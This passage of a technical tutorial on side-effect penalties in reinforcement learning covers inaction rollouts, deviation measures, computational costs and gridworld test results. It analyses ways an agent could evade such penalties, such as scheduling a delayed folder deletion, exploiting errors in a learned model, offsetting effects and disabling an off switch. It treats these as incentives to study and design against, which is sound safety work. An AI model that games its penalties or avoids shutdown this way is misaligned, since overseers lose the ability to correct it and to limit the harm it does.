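3. If the measure compares values and the effect reduces what the agent can achieve, could the agent still prevent it after the action? If not, the penalty arrives at once. If it could, the penalty is at most a fraction $1 - \gamma^k$ of the value at stake, where $k$ is the number of steps the agent would need to get back to the baseline state.
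4. If the effect increases what the agent can achieve, as avoiding shutdown does, could the agent have done the same thing one step later? If so, nearly all of the gain escapes. With the truncated difference, gains escape in any case.

A coding agent might schedule a job to delete a folder at midnight. The folder is still there after the action, so a measure that compares the files on the disk shows no change. A value measure shows almost no loss either, because the agent could cancel the job with one command. At midnight the job also runs in the baseline, so the agent never receives a penalty for the deletion. If the agent had instead sent the request to a server that doesn't accept cancellations, a value measure would show the loss immediately, provided that at least one auxiliary reward function depends on the files.

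## Adding inaction rollouts to the penalty

The one-step comparison ends too early to detect the midnight deletion. A designer can extend it with inaction rollouts, the sequences of states that a model of the environment predicts if the agent does nothing from then on. The folder disappears at midnight in a rollout that starts just after the agent schedules the job, but survives in one that starts from the baseline state, where the job doesn't exist. The penalty then depends on how much the two sequences differ.

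As before, $I(s)$ is the state that follows $s$ after a no-op. Write $I^k(s)$ for the state after $k$ no-ops, so that $I^0(s)$ is $s$ itself. After each action $a_t$, the program that computes the reward goes through these steps:

1. Record the actual state $s_{t+1}$ and predict the baseline state $s'_{t+1} = I(s_t)$.
2. Predict the rollout from the actual state: $s_{t+1},\ I(s_{t+1}),\ I^2(s_{t+1}), \dots$
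3. Predict the rollout from the baseline state: $s'_{t+1},\ I(s'_{t+1}),\ I^2(s'_{t+1}), \dots$
4. Compare the two rollouts, matching states that lie the same number of no-ops ahead.
5. Multiply the result by $\beta$, subtract it from the task reward, and discard both rollouts.

The extra no-ops are only simulated, so the agent doesn't pause. If its last action was a no-op, both rollouts start from the same state. In a deterministic environment they are then identical, so the agent still gets no penalty for doing nothing. The penalty still depends only on the previous state and the action, which preserves the Markov property.

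Steps 2 and 3 require a simulator or other model of the environment, as Lindner and colleagues point out. An AUP agent doesn't need one for the one-step comparison. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the AUP agents with rollouts used a perfect model of the gridworld to predict states, but took the auxiliary values of those states from an agent that had learned them without a model. Lindner and colleagues also question whether the rollout from the actual state should assume inaction, but both rollouts assume it here.

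### Comparing the rollouts at one later step

Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single point. The designer chooses a horizon of $n$ further no-ops, and the penalty is the deviation between the two states at that horizon:

$$d\big(I^n(s_{t+1});\ I^n(s'_{t+1})\big).$$

When $n = 0$, this is the one-step comparison. Naiff and Goel describe the same calculation starting from the state before the action. They compare the action followed by $\tau - 1$ no-ops with $\tau$ no-ops, where $\tau = n + 1$.

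Suppose the agent moves a vase from the floor to a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off and breaks two steps later. Let the value of a state be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken.

| Further no-ops | Rollout from the actual state | Value | Rollout from the baseline state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At the start of the belt | 1 | On the floor | 1 |
| 1 | At the end of the belt | 1 | On the floor | 1 |
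| 2 | Broken | 0 | On the floor | 1 |
| 3 or more | Broken | 0 | On the floor | 1 |

A horizon of one step gives a penalty of 0, because the vase is still whole in both rollouts. A horizon of two or more steps gives a penalty of 1, the same as for smashing the vase immediately.

In the off-switch example, one more no-op after the baseline state leads to shutdown and a value of 0, so a one-step horizon is enough to raise the penalty from almost nothing to 250.

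The agents in Turner and colleagues' experiments made the comparison at time step 9. The rollout length didn't affect the results as long as it left time for the relevant events, which is easy to ensure in a gridworld whose episodes last at most 20 steps. In a larger environment, the designer may not know how long the rollout needs to be. Krakovna and colleagues object that a comparison at one step doesn't account for effects that appear after it. For example, if the vase breaks one step after the rollout ends, the penalty is 0.

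### Comparing the rollouts at every later step

Krakovna and colleagues instead use all the states in each rollout. For a source of value $x$, such as an auxiliary reward function, they define the rollout value of a state as

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(I^k(s)\big).$$

This is a weighted average of the values along the rollout. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the state itself has weight 0.1, the next state 0.09, the one after that 0.081, and so on. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1, so rollout values are on the same scale as ordinary values. If nothing in the environment changes by itself, every state in the rollout is the same, so the rollout value equals the ordinary value.

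The formula can also be interpreted as describing an agent that waits before pursuing $x$. The agent stays idle, but before each no-op there is a probability of $1-\gamma$ that it stops waiting and starts to pursue $x$ as well as it can. The rollout value is the value it can expect at that moment. The average wait is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 9 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and 99 for 0.99. Krakovna and colleagues interpret a discount factor similarly in their 2020 paper, where $1-\gamma$ is the probability at each step that the current task ends and a new one begins.

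For the vase on the belt, the values along the actual rollout are 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two rollout values are

$$RV(\text{actual}) = 0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, \qquad RV(\text{baseline}) = 0.1 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 1.$$

The difference is 0.81, which is 0.9². In general, if the vase breaks after $D$ further no-ops, the rollout value of the actual state is $1 - \gamma^D$ and the penalty is $\gamma^D$.

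The example shows how rollouts deal with avertable effects. A rollout makes the agent wait before it pursues $x$, and by the third state it is too late to fetch the vase.

### The modified deviation measures

Krakovna and colleagues apply rollouts to all the deviation measures they study. Write $s$ for the actual state and $s'$ for the baseline state. The simplest measure, unreachability, was one minus the reachability of the baseline state. Its modified form averages reachability over the matched pairs of states:

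$$d_{SUR}(s; s') = 1 - (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, R\big(I^k(s);\ I^k(s')\big).$$

For the measures based on value differences, they replace each value with a rollout value:

$$d_{SVD}(s; s') = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(RV_x(s') - RV_x(s)\big).$$

Relative reachability and attainable utility both keep the same sources of value $x$, weights $w_x$ and function $f$ as in the versions without rollouts. The discount factor $\gamma$ in these formulas sets how much the later states in a rollout count. It is separate from $\gamma_r$, which sets how much a longer route lowers the reachability or value of a state.

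If we ignore the agent's position, the vase can be in four states: on the floor, at the start of the belt, at the end of the belt, or broken. We use $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma_r = 1$.

- **Unreachability.** The agent can return the vase to the floor from either position on the belt, but not after it breaks. The reachabilities are 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, and the penalty is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81.
- **Relative reachability.** Each of the three states with a whole vase loses 0.81 in rollout value. The broken state is reachable throughout, so it loses nothing. The average is 3 × 0.81 / 4, or about 0.61.

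Without rollouts both penalties would be 0, because the agent can still take the vase off the belt.

The attainable utility example used an auxiliary reward function that gives a reward of 1 for putting flowers in the vase. The vase breaks after five steps, and $\gamma_r$ is 0.9. Putting the vase on the belt lowered the value from 0.81 to 0.729, so the penalty without rollouts was 0.081. In the rollout, the value stays at 0.729 for five states and then drops to 0, which gives a rollout value of 0.729 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 0.30. The baseline value is still 0.81, so the penalty is now about 0.51, six times as large as before.

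With a value measure, rollouts don't change the penalty for an effect the agent can no longer prevent, if the agent's options would otherwise have stayed the same. When the agent pushes a vase off a balcony and can't catch it, the value for arranging flowers is 0 in every state of the rollout, so it doesn't matter how long the fall takes. Only the delay before the agent's last chance to prevent the harm reduces the penalty, whereas with a measure that counts broken vases, the whole delay until the vase breaks reduces it.

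### How delay and duration change the penalty

Under the all-horizon comparison, the penalty decreases gradually as the delay grows. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delay of 200 steps multiplies the penalty by $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13. Suppose the coding agent takes one action per minute and, at 20:40, schedules the deletion for midnight. If a value of 1 depends on the folder, the penalty is 0.13, compared with 1 for deleting the folder immediately. The agent could reduce the penalty almost to zero by delaying the deletion another 24 hours.

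A designer who wants an effect delayed by 200 steps to keep half its penalty needs $\gamma = 0.5^{1/200}$, about 0.9965. The program then has to predict further ahead, which takes more computation. Multiplying $\beta$ by 7.5 would also restore the full penalty for the midnight job, but it would make the penalty for every immediate effect 7.5 times as large.

The right discount factor also depends on the length of a time step. If the agent on the balcony acts once per second, the vase breaks two no-ops after the push, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ a count of broken vases gives a penalty of 0.81. If the agent acts ten times per second, the vase breaks 24 no-ops after the push and the penalty falls to 0.08. The designer can correct for this by using the tenth root of 0.9, about 0.9895, as the discount factor, which gives a penalty of 0.78.

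How long an effect lasts also matters. In the next table, the value is 1 while someone could use the vase and 0 while it is broken or locked away. The all-horizon column uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and the absolute difference.

| What the agent does | No rollout | Horizon of 1 step | Horizon of 8 steps | All horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smashes the vase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causes it to break 2 steps later | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
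| Causes it to break 10 steps later | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Locks it in a cupboard that opens by itself 3 steps later | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Smashes a vase that would have broken by itself 5 steps later | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |

The last two rows show that a longer single horizon can also miss effects. After eight steps, the locked cupboard has opened again, and the vase that would have broken by itself is broken in both rollouts. A designer who cares only about lasting differences may accept this. But someone might have caught the vase in the five steps before it would have broken, and the single comparison gives the agent no reason to preserve that chance. The all-horizon version gives both actions a moderate penalty.

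### Rescuing a vase and putting it back

Rollouts capture good effects as well as harmful ones. Suppose the vase is already on the belt, three steps from breaking, and the agent takes it off. The vase stays whole throughout the actual rollout, so its rollout value is 1. In the baseline state, which follows a no-op instead, the vase is two steps from breaking and its rollout value is 0.19. The rescue is a gain of 0.81. The absolute difference penalizes this gain by 0.81, while the truncated difference, which counts only losses, gives a penalty of 0.

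If the agent then puts the vase back, the vase breaks in the rollout from the actual state but stays on the floor in the rollout from the baseline state. This is a loss of 0.81, and it counts under both differences.

| What the agent does | Total penalty, absolute difference | Total penalty, truncated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rescues the vase and keeps it safe | 0.81 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase, then puts it back | 1.62 | 0.81 |

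Without rollouts, the agent ended with 49 whether or not it put the vase back. With rollouts, putting the vase back always incurs an extra penalty of $0.81\beta$, which gives the agent a reason to leave the rescued vase where it is.

The truncated difference removes the penalty for the rescue entirely only if reachability is undiscounted. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, relative reachability still gives a small penalty, because breaking the vase now takes longer than it would have if the agent had left it on the belt.

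With the absolute difference, the agent also does slightly better by rescuing the vase early. If it waits until a no-op would let the vase break at once, the penalty for the rescue is 1 instead of 0.81.

### Calculating rollout values step by step

The infinite sum in the rollout value is easier to calculate as a recursion, a formula that gives the value for one state in terms of the next. To derive it, separate the term for $k = 0$ from the rest:

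$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V_x(s) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(I^k(s)\big).$$

Every remaining term contains at least one factor of $\gamma$ and at least one no-op. Taking out one of each leaves the original sum, starting from $I(s)$ instead of $s$:

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V_x(s) + \gamma\,RV_x\big(I(s)\big).$$

We can check this on the belt by working backwards. A broken vase stays broken, so its rollout value is 0. At the end of the belt the rollout value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and at the start it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, as before. A vase on the floor stays there, so $RV = 0.1 + 0.9\,RV$, which gives $RV = 1$.

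The same method works for unreachability. Separating the first pair of states gives

$$d_{SUR}(s; s') = (1-\gamma)\big(1 - R(s; s')\big) + \gamma\, d_{SUR}\big(I(s);\ I(s')\big).$$

Compared with a vase on the floor, this is 1 for a broken vase, 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for a vase at the end of the belt, and 0.81 for one at the start.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper prints different recursions, which do not follow from its own definitions. For the rollout value it has

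$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\big(V_x(s) + \gamma\,RV_x(I(s))\big),$$

which multiplies the second term by an extra $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each later state would then count 0.09 times as much as the one before it, instead of 0.9 times. The vase on the floor would have a rollout value of about 0.110 and the vase on the belt 0.109. Their difference, and therefore the penalty, would be about 0.0009 instead of 0.81, so the delayed effect would almost vanish from the penalty.

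The printed recursion for unreachability has the same extra factor and also uses $R$ where the definition requires $1 - R$. It gives about 0.11 when the two states are identical and 0 when the agent can never reach the baseline again. Training with it would therefore penalize an agent for doing nothing but not for doing irreversible damage. Implementations should use the recursions derived above.

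Both recursions assume that a no-op leads from each state to exactly one next state. In a random environment, the recursion for the rollout value still works if $RV_x(I(s))$ is replaced by its probability-weighted average over the possible next states. Unreachability is harder to adapt because it compares states in pairs, so the designer also has to decide how to pair the outcomes of the two rollouts. Krakovna and colleagues' implementation assumes a deterministic environment, which they say the off-switch gridworld is not, so they have no results of their own there for the stepwise baseline.

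One way to match the outcomes may be to give both rollouts the same random events. Krakovna and colleagues consider this for their future-tasks method in the 2020 paper, using the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. This suggests comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average over all occasions. In a simulator, the designer can do this by fixing the random seed, the number that determines all the random events, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it outside a simulator.

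### When gains and losses cancel

The rollout value adds up the values along each rollout before the deviation measure takes the difference. An early gain can therefore hide a later loss. Suppose an auxiliary value is the amount of power that a generator can supply, and the agent overloads the generator. Compared with the baseline, one more unit of power is available now, two fewer are available at the next step, and there is no difference after that. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the change in rollout value is

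$$0.5 \times \big(1 + 0.5 \times (-2)\big) = 0.$$

The penalty is 0, although power is first higher and then lower than it would have been. The truncated difference also gives 0, even though it is meant to ignore gains. The extra unit of power alone would not affect the penalty, but here it cancels the loss that follows.

A stricter version takes the difference at each step and applies $f$ before adding up:

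$$\sum_x w_x\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k f\Big(V_x\big(I^k(s')\big) - V_x\big(I^k(s)\big)\Big).$$

For the generator, the absolute difference now gives 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 1. The truncated difference, which counts the loss but not the gain, gives 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.5.

Exact cancellation depends on the discount factor, but partial cancellation is common. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the absolute difference, the same generator gets a penalty of 0.08 from the rollout values and 0.28 from the stricter version. The stricter penalty is always at least as large as the other. The two are equal when no value is lower than the baseline's at one step and higher at another. This is why the order of summing made no difference in the examples with a single value for the vase.

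The disadvantage of the stricter version is that it may need a separate number for every pair of states, up to a million in an environment with a thousand states. With the less strict version, a program can store one rollout value per state for each source of value and reuse it in every comparison. Modified unreachability also has to handle pairs, but it already scores each step separately. Because unreachability never falls below 0, a moment when the baseline is easy to reach can't make up for a later one when it is out of reach.

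## Estimating and reducing the cost of rollouts

A program that uses rollouts has to predict the states in each one and look up their values. If the environment is random, it also has to repeat the predictions enough times to average out the effects of chance.

### The model that rollouts require

Rollouts need a model that predicts the result of a no-op in every state, which is smaller than a full model of the environment. In a gridworld with five actions, a full model has five outcomes for each state and a no-op model has one. The smaller model is enough for an agent that learns by trial and error, because the environment supplies the state that follows each real action. Krakovna and colleagues took this approach. An agent that plans ahead must also predict the result of every action it considers, so it needs the full model.

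The no-op model has to be accurate in unusual states too. If a robot has never stood idle after putting a vase on a moving belt, it has no data on what happens next.

Another difficulty with a learned model is that training favours any behaviour that scores well under it, including behaviour that benefits from its errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores higher than another under the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Suppose a no-op model wrongly predicts that vases stay put on one stretch of a belt. An agent can then leave vases there without a penalty, and will learn to do so if it helps with its task.

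The same paper derives a "safe horizon" within which planning keeps such reversals below a chosen tolerance, which is a reason to prefer short rollouts. Longer rollouts also accumulate more errors. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step gets a whole nine-step rollout right 91% of the time, but a 300-step rollout right only 5% of the time.

### Counting the work for one decision

The planning agents in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds chose among five actions, looked nine steps ahead and used 30 auxiliary reward functions. To evaluate one action, the planner predicts the result of that action and then of eight no-ops. This takes nine model steps, or 45 for all five actions. The no-op is one of the five, so its rollout also serves as the baseline, which needs no extra predictions.

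If the planner compares only the last states, it looks up 5 × 30 = 150 values. If it compares the rollouts at all nine steps, it looks up 1,350 values, but the number of model steps stays at 45. When the model is a slow simulator and the values are in a table, comparing at all nine steps therefore takes little more time than comparing only the last states.

An agent that learns by trial and error has to compare only the action it took with the no-op. The environment supplies the first state of the actual rollout, so that rollout takes eight predictions and the baseline rollout takes nine. Each training step therefore takes 17 predictions, with 60 look-ups at one horizon or 540 at all nine. Krakovna and colleagues trained for 10,000 episodes, which last 20 steps each in their vase gridworld, so training there would take 3.4 million predictions. A gridworld program can make them quickly, but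 a physics simulator that needs a tenth of a second for each would take about 94 hours.

Nine steps may also be too few. The rollout value is an infinite sum, and its first $n$ states carry $1-\gamma^n$ of the total weight. Covering 95% of the weight takes 29 states with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 299 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Keeping half the penalty for an effect delayed by 200 steps requires a discount factor of about 0.9965. At that discount factor, the same coverage takes roughly 860 states per rollout, or 4,300 model steps for each decision among five actions.

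In a small deterministic environment, the recursion avoids this growth because it requires one no-op prediction per state, whatever the discount factor. With 1,000 states and 30 auxiliary reward functions, the program makes 1,000 predictions and stores 30,000 rollout values.

### The cost of the values

Computing relative reachability exactly requires a reachability value for every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider intractable beyond gridworlds. Their program estimated these values from experience. It first treated all states as unreachable from one another, then after each move updated every pair whose route could include that move. For larger environments, they suggest using a set of representative states instead of all states.

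AUP needs one learned Q-function for each auxiliary reward function. Turner and colleagues' gridworld agents updated all 30 Q-functions after every move, so a larger set required more computation but no additional moves. The agents spent the first 4,000 of their 6,000 training episodes exploring at random to learn these functions.

The difference matters more as environments grow. In a 2020 paper on complex environments, Turner and colleagues estimate that the gridworlds have dozens of states and SafeLife has billions. A billion states would make 10¹⁸ pairs of states.

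### Random environments

In the earlier example, a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, whatever the agent does. The value is 1 if the vase survives and 0 if it breaks. If the program simulates the two rollouts with separate random events, the vase breaks in exactly one of them 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If the penalty is the absolute difference in value, an action that doesn't affect the vase then gets an average penalty of 0.18.

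The program can average the values over many rollouts before taking the difference, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts. With 100 rollouts on each side, chance still produces an average penalty of about 0.03. Reducing this to 0.003 takes 10,000 rollouts on each side. For the planner with five actions, even 100 rollouts per action would require 4,500 model steps per decision.

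Giving both rollouts the same random events makes this averaging unnecessary, because the visitor then breaks the vase in both or in neither. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, calculate how much variance this removes. They write the outcome of each action as $C + E$, where $C$ is the part due to chance events that the action doesn't affect. Subtracting one outcome from the other cancels $C$ if the rollouts share these events, but separate events add $2\,\mathrm{Var}(C)$ to the variance of the difference. In the vase example, $\mathrm{Var}(C)$ is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so separate events add 0.18.

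Shared events are available only in a simulator. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how much this matters for the simpler problem of estimating from records how often an action leaves someone immediately worse off than a reference action would have. Each record contains the outcome of only one action, so the analyst cannot estimate the correlation between the two outcomes from the data and has to assume one.

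Suppose an action earns 1 point more than the reference on average, and both outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. By the paper's formula, the action harms 36% of people if the outcomes are uncorrelated, 13% if their correlation is 0.9, and nobody if it is 1. The same records are consistent with all three correlations, so the paper recommends trying a range of them. A designer who wanted to learn a shared-event comparison from records would have the same problem at every step of the rollout.

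*SafeLife 1.0* compares distributions of states instead of single states. At the end of an episode, the test program runs the board for another 1,000 steps and records how often each type of cell occupies each square. It does the same for a copy of the board on which the agent never acted. It then computes the earth-mover distance between the two records, roughly the least shifting needed to turn one into the other.

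The sampling error is about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 states. The paper says this baseline takes a lot of computation and recommends the measure only for testing. Training on the measure would also make it a less reliable test, because agents could learn to satisfy that one measure.

All 1,000 samples come from a single run. This works because SafeLife boards soon settle down or keep fluctuating in a similar way. It would not work in the visitor example, because the vase ends up either broken or whole in a single run, which isn't enough to estimate the 10% chance.

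### Chaotic environments

In a chaotic environment, a small change grows until the two rollouts have little in common. This can happen in SafeLife, where cells next to the agent neither come to life nor die, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern just by walking past it. Using the same random events in both rollouts doesn't prevent the divergence, because the action itself causes it.

Lindner and colleagues explain that the penalty then becomes large for almost every action, so the agent does best by doing nothing. If the designer lowers $\beta$ so that the agent acts, the penalty may no longer prevent serious damage, because it doesn't distinguish damage from chaotic change. Better predictions make the problem worse, because a robot with an excellent physics model might foresee that its walk across a field will alter next month's weather, which a robot with a rough model doesn't foresee.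 Describing states in less detail helps only partly, since the weather would differ even in a coarse description.

Lindner and colleagues propose comparing each later state's probability given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline actions, averaging over all outside disturbances. They credit the idea to Armstrong and Levinstein. Suppose a flood has a 5% chance next spring whether or not the robot crosses the field. A flood may occur in one rollout and not the other, but there is no penalty because the probabilities are equal. If the robot blocks a drain and raises the chance to 20%, the difference is 0.15. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that worked this way, though SafeLife's test measure is close.

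Comparing probabilities can miss effects that using shared random events would detect. For example, an agent might keep the visitor away from the vase but break the vase on one day in ten, chosen at random. The probability of a broken vase is still 10%, so the penalty is zero. With shared events, the program would compare each day with the same day without the agent, and the vase's condition would differ on 18% of days. Shared events are therefore better when an action leaves most chance events unchanged, and probabilities are better when every action disturbs them.

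### Cheaper versions of the penalty

A designer can shorten the rollouts, use fewer auxiliary reward functions, or omit the rollouts. The table shows how much computation the planner with five actions needs for one decision.

| Version | Model steps | Value look-ups | Effects it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine steps, 30 functions | 45 | 1,350 | Those that appear after step 9 |
| Step 9 only, 30 functions | 45 | 150 | Those that appear later or have ended by then |
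| First three steps, 30 functions | 15 | 450 | Those that appear after step 3 |
| All nine steps, 5 functions | 45 | 225 | Those that none of the 5 functions reflects |
| No rollout, 30 functions | 0 | 150 | Most delayed effects that the agent could still avert |

Shorter rollouts save model steps, while fewer auxiliary reward functions save only look-ups and training, so the better choice depends on whether the model steps or the look-ups and training take longer. In one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, five randomly generated functions were enough to prevent the side effect. Leaving out the rollouts removes the need for a model, but the penalty then misses the midnight deletion again.

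Naiff and Goel describe another option, in which the agent chooses a whole policy for the next $\tau$ steps and the program compares the result with that of $\tau$ no-ops. This replaces $\tau$ separate comparisons with one. But it amounts to an initial inaction baseline that restarts every $\tau$ steps, so offsetting becomes possible again within each block.

### AUP in SafeLife without rollouts

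In 2020 Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli extended AUP from gridworlds to SafeLife by using the version that needs the least computation. They dropped the rollouts and the environment model, and used only one auxiliary reward function. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used its observations to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder reduced each observation to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning the Q-function for that reward and 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty.

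The researchers compared the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty. Their side-effect score measured damage to green cell patterns, which did not affect the task reward.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns on a still board | 27.8% | Higher |
| The same, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
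| Remove red cells from a still board | About 75% | About the same |

Each run with AUP took 8 GPU-hours, compared with 6 without it. Turner and colleagues also tested a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. This penalty prevented more damage than AUP on two of the still boards but earned less reward, and it usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random. AUP performed worse with more than two auxiliary reward functions, which surprised the researchers because more functions had helped in the gridworlds.

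The score compared the board at the end of the episode with an undisturbed copy, so it included damage that took many steps to develop. The one-step penalty could prevent some of this damage because destroying a pattern may lower the auxiliary value immediately. The experiments didn't include rollouts, so we don't know how much of the remaining damage they would have prevented. Turner and colleagues also warn that the auxiliary values may not reflect effects far from the agent.

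*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) still uses the one-step comparison, applying it to language-model agents. It compares each action with a baseline action and replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions.

### Learning rollout values from experience

Krakovna and colleagues left it to future work to compute the baseline without a model. The following derivation from their definition suggests one way to do it. In reinforcement learning, the value $U(s)$ of always following a fixed policy satisfies

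$$U(s) = \rho(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U(s')],$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the reward in state $s$ and $s'$ is the next state under that policy. The rollout value satisfies

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)V_x(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[RV_x(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the state after a no-op. The two equations are the same if the policy is to do nothing and the reward is $(1-\gamma)V_x(s)$. The rollout value is therefore the value of the inaction policy with $V_x$, scaled by $1-\gamma$, as its reward.

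An agent can learn such a value without simulating anything. Each time it takes a no-op and moves from $s$ to $s'$, the program adjusts its estimate:

$$RV_x(s) \leftarrow RV_x(s) + \alpha\big[(1-\gamma)V_x(s) + \gamma RV_x(s') - RV_x(s)\big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each observation moves the estimate. Take the vase that breaks after two no-ops on the belt, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 1$ and all estimates starting at 0. When the agent first watches a vase fall off the end, the estimate for "end of the belt" becomes 0.1. When it next watches a vase move from the start to the end, the estimate for "start of the belt" becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, the same as in the simulated rollout.

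In a deterministic environment, the agent doesn't need a prediction of the baseline state either. Rearranging the recursion gives

$$RV_x(I(s_t)) = \frac{RV_x(s_t) - (1-\gamma)V_x(s_t)}{\gamma}.$$

For a vase on the floor, both values on the right are 1, so the baseline rollout value is (1 − 0.1)/0.9 = 1. The penalty for moving the vase to the start of the belt is then 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, as before, but computing it requires no model steps. In a random environment, the agent would instead learn the average rollout value that follows each action, including the no-op, and compare those averages.

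With this method, the agent has to take no-ops in the states that matter during training, so some vases have to break, and a coding agent would have to let the midnight job delete a folder, preferably in a test copy. The learned values are averages, so they don't control for chance the way shared random events do. The penalty may also be a small difference between two large estimates, so modest errors in either could exceed it. Nobody appears to have trained a side-effect penalty this way.

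Learning the difference directly could help with the last problem. In 2020, Turner and colleagues suggested that an agent could learn how much better or worse each action is than inaction, instead of learning full Q-values. In 2026, Chen and colleagues built a similar model, but to choose good actions. From each starting state, they simulated every candidate action followed by the same 11 randomly chosen actions, with the same random events each time. They then trained a network to predict how each action's result differed from the average over all actions.

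A designer could adapt this to inaction rollouts by replacing the random later actions with no-ops and having the network predict the auxiliary values. Subtracting its prediction for the no-op from its prediction for another action would then estimate the difference between their rollouts.

Chen and colleagues tested their model on four simulated control tasks, with random signals that no action could affect mixed into the observations. They measured how often it picked the best first action for a goal it had not seen in training. On a pole-and-cart task, the model picked correctly more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 25% for a network of the same size that predicted whole future states. On a two-jointed arm, the figures were 96% and 26%. On a walking robot, they were 31% and 30%, where guessing would give 20%.

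The method still needs a simulator that can return to the same state for each action. With five actions, 12 steps per rollout and the 20,000 training states that Chen and colleagues used, training takes 1.2 million simulated steps. This total grows in proportion to the number of actions. After training, one pass through the network for each action replaces the rollouts. Chen and colleagues also outline a version that learns from ordinary records without a resettable simulator, but they have not tested it.

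## Testing the penalty in small environments

Researchers test side-effect penalties in gridworlds because a few squares are enough to isolate one bad incentive. The main results date from 2019, when two groups compared several versions of the penalty in environments built for the purpose. A test of this kind has five steps:

1. Build an environment in which the task gives the agent an opportunity to cause one particular side effect.
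2. Write a performance function that scores both the task and the side effect, and hide it from the agent.
3. Train an agent without a penalty, to see what the task reward alone leads to.
4. Train agents with different versions of the penalty, changing one design choice at a time.
5. Compare the results with the incentives that the theory predicts.

The two groups' environments overlap, so this table puts similar ones together.

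| Environment | What the agent might do | Designs that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Box, or Options | Push a box into a corner and be unable to get it out | No penalty; unreachability |
| Damage | Bump into a person, who then disappears | No penalty |
| Sushi, or Interference | Stop a dish or a pallet from reaching a person | Starting-state baseline |
| Vase, or Offset | Rescue a vase from a belt, then put it back | Initial inaction baseline |
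| Correction | Disable its off switch | One-step comparison; counting losses only |

### Comparing baselines and deviation measures

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in three environments called Sushi, Vase and Box. In Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box down into a corner, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the right. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move.

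Unreachability penalizes both routes equally. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back, but the agent then ends up on the other side of the box. The agent can't return to the exact starting state after either push, so both pushes score 1 and the agent takes the shorter route.

Relative reachability also depends on how many other states the agent can no longer reach. Suppose Box has 100 states, and the agent can still reach 90 of them after pushing the box to the right but only 20 after pushing it into the corner. The penalties are then 0.1 and 0.8. If the route that pushes the box to the right takes two more moves and the agent incurs the penalty once, that route is better for any $\beta$ above about 2.9.

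Krakovna and colleagues combined the three baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They also varied the discounting ($\gamma_r$ of 0.99 or 1) and used either truncated or absolute differences, which gave eight penalties for each baseline. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. Its share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to zero over the first 9,000 episodes and stayed at zero for the last 1,000.

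The experiments covered eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300, and the reported results use the one with the best hidden performance over the last 100 episodes. Scores are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in Sushi, 0.98 in Vase and 0 in Box.

| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
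|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Initial inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass only if undiscounted | Fail |
| Initial inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass only if undiscounted and truncated | Pass |
| Initial inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Fail if absolute, mixed if truncated | Pass |
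| Stepwise, with rollouts | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

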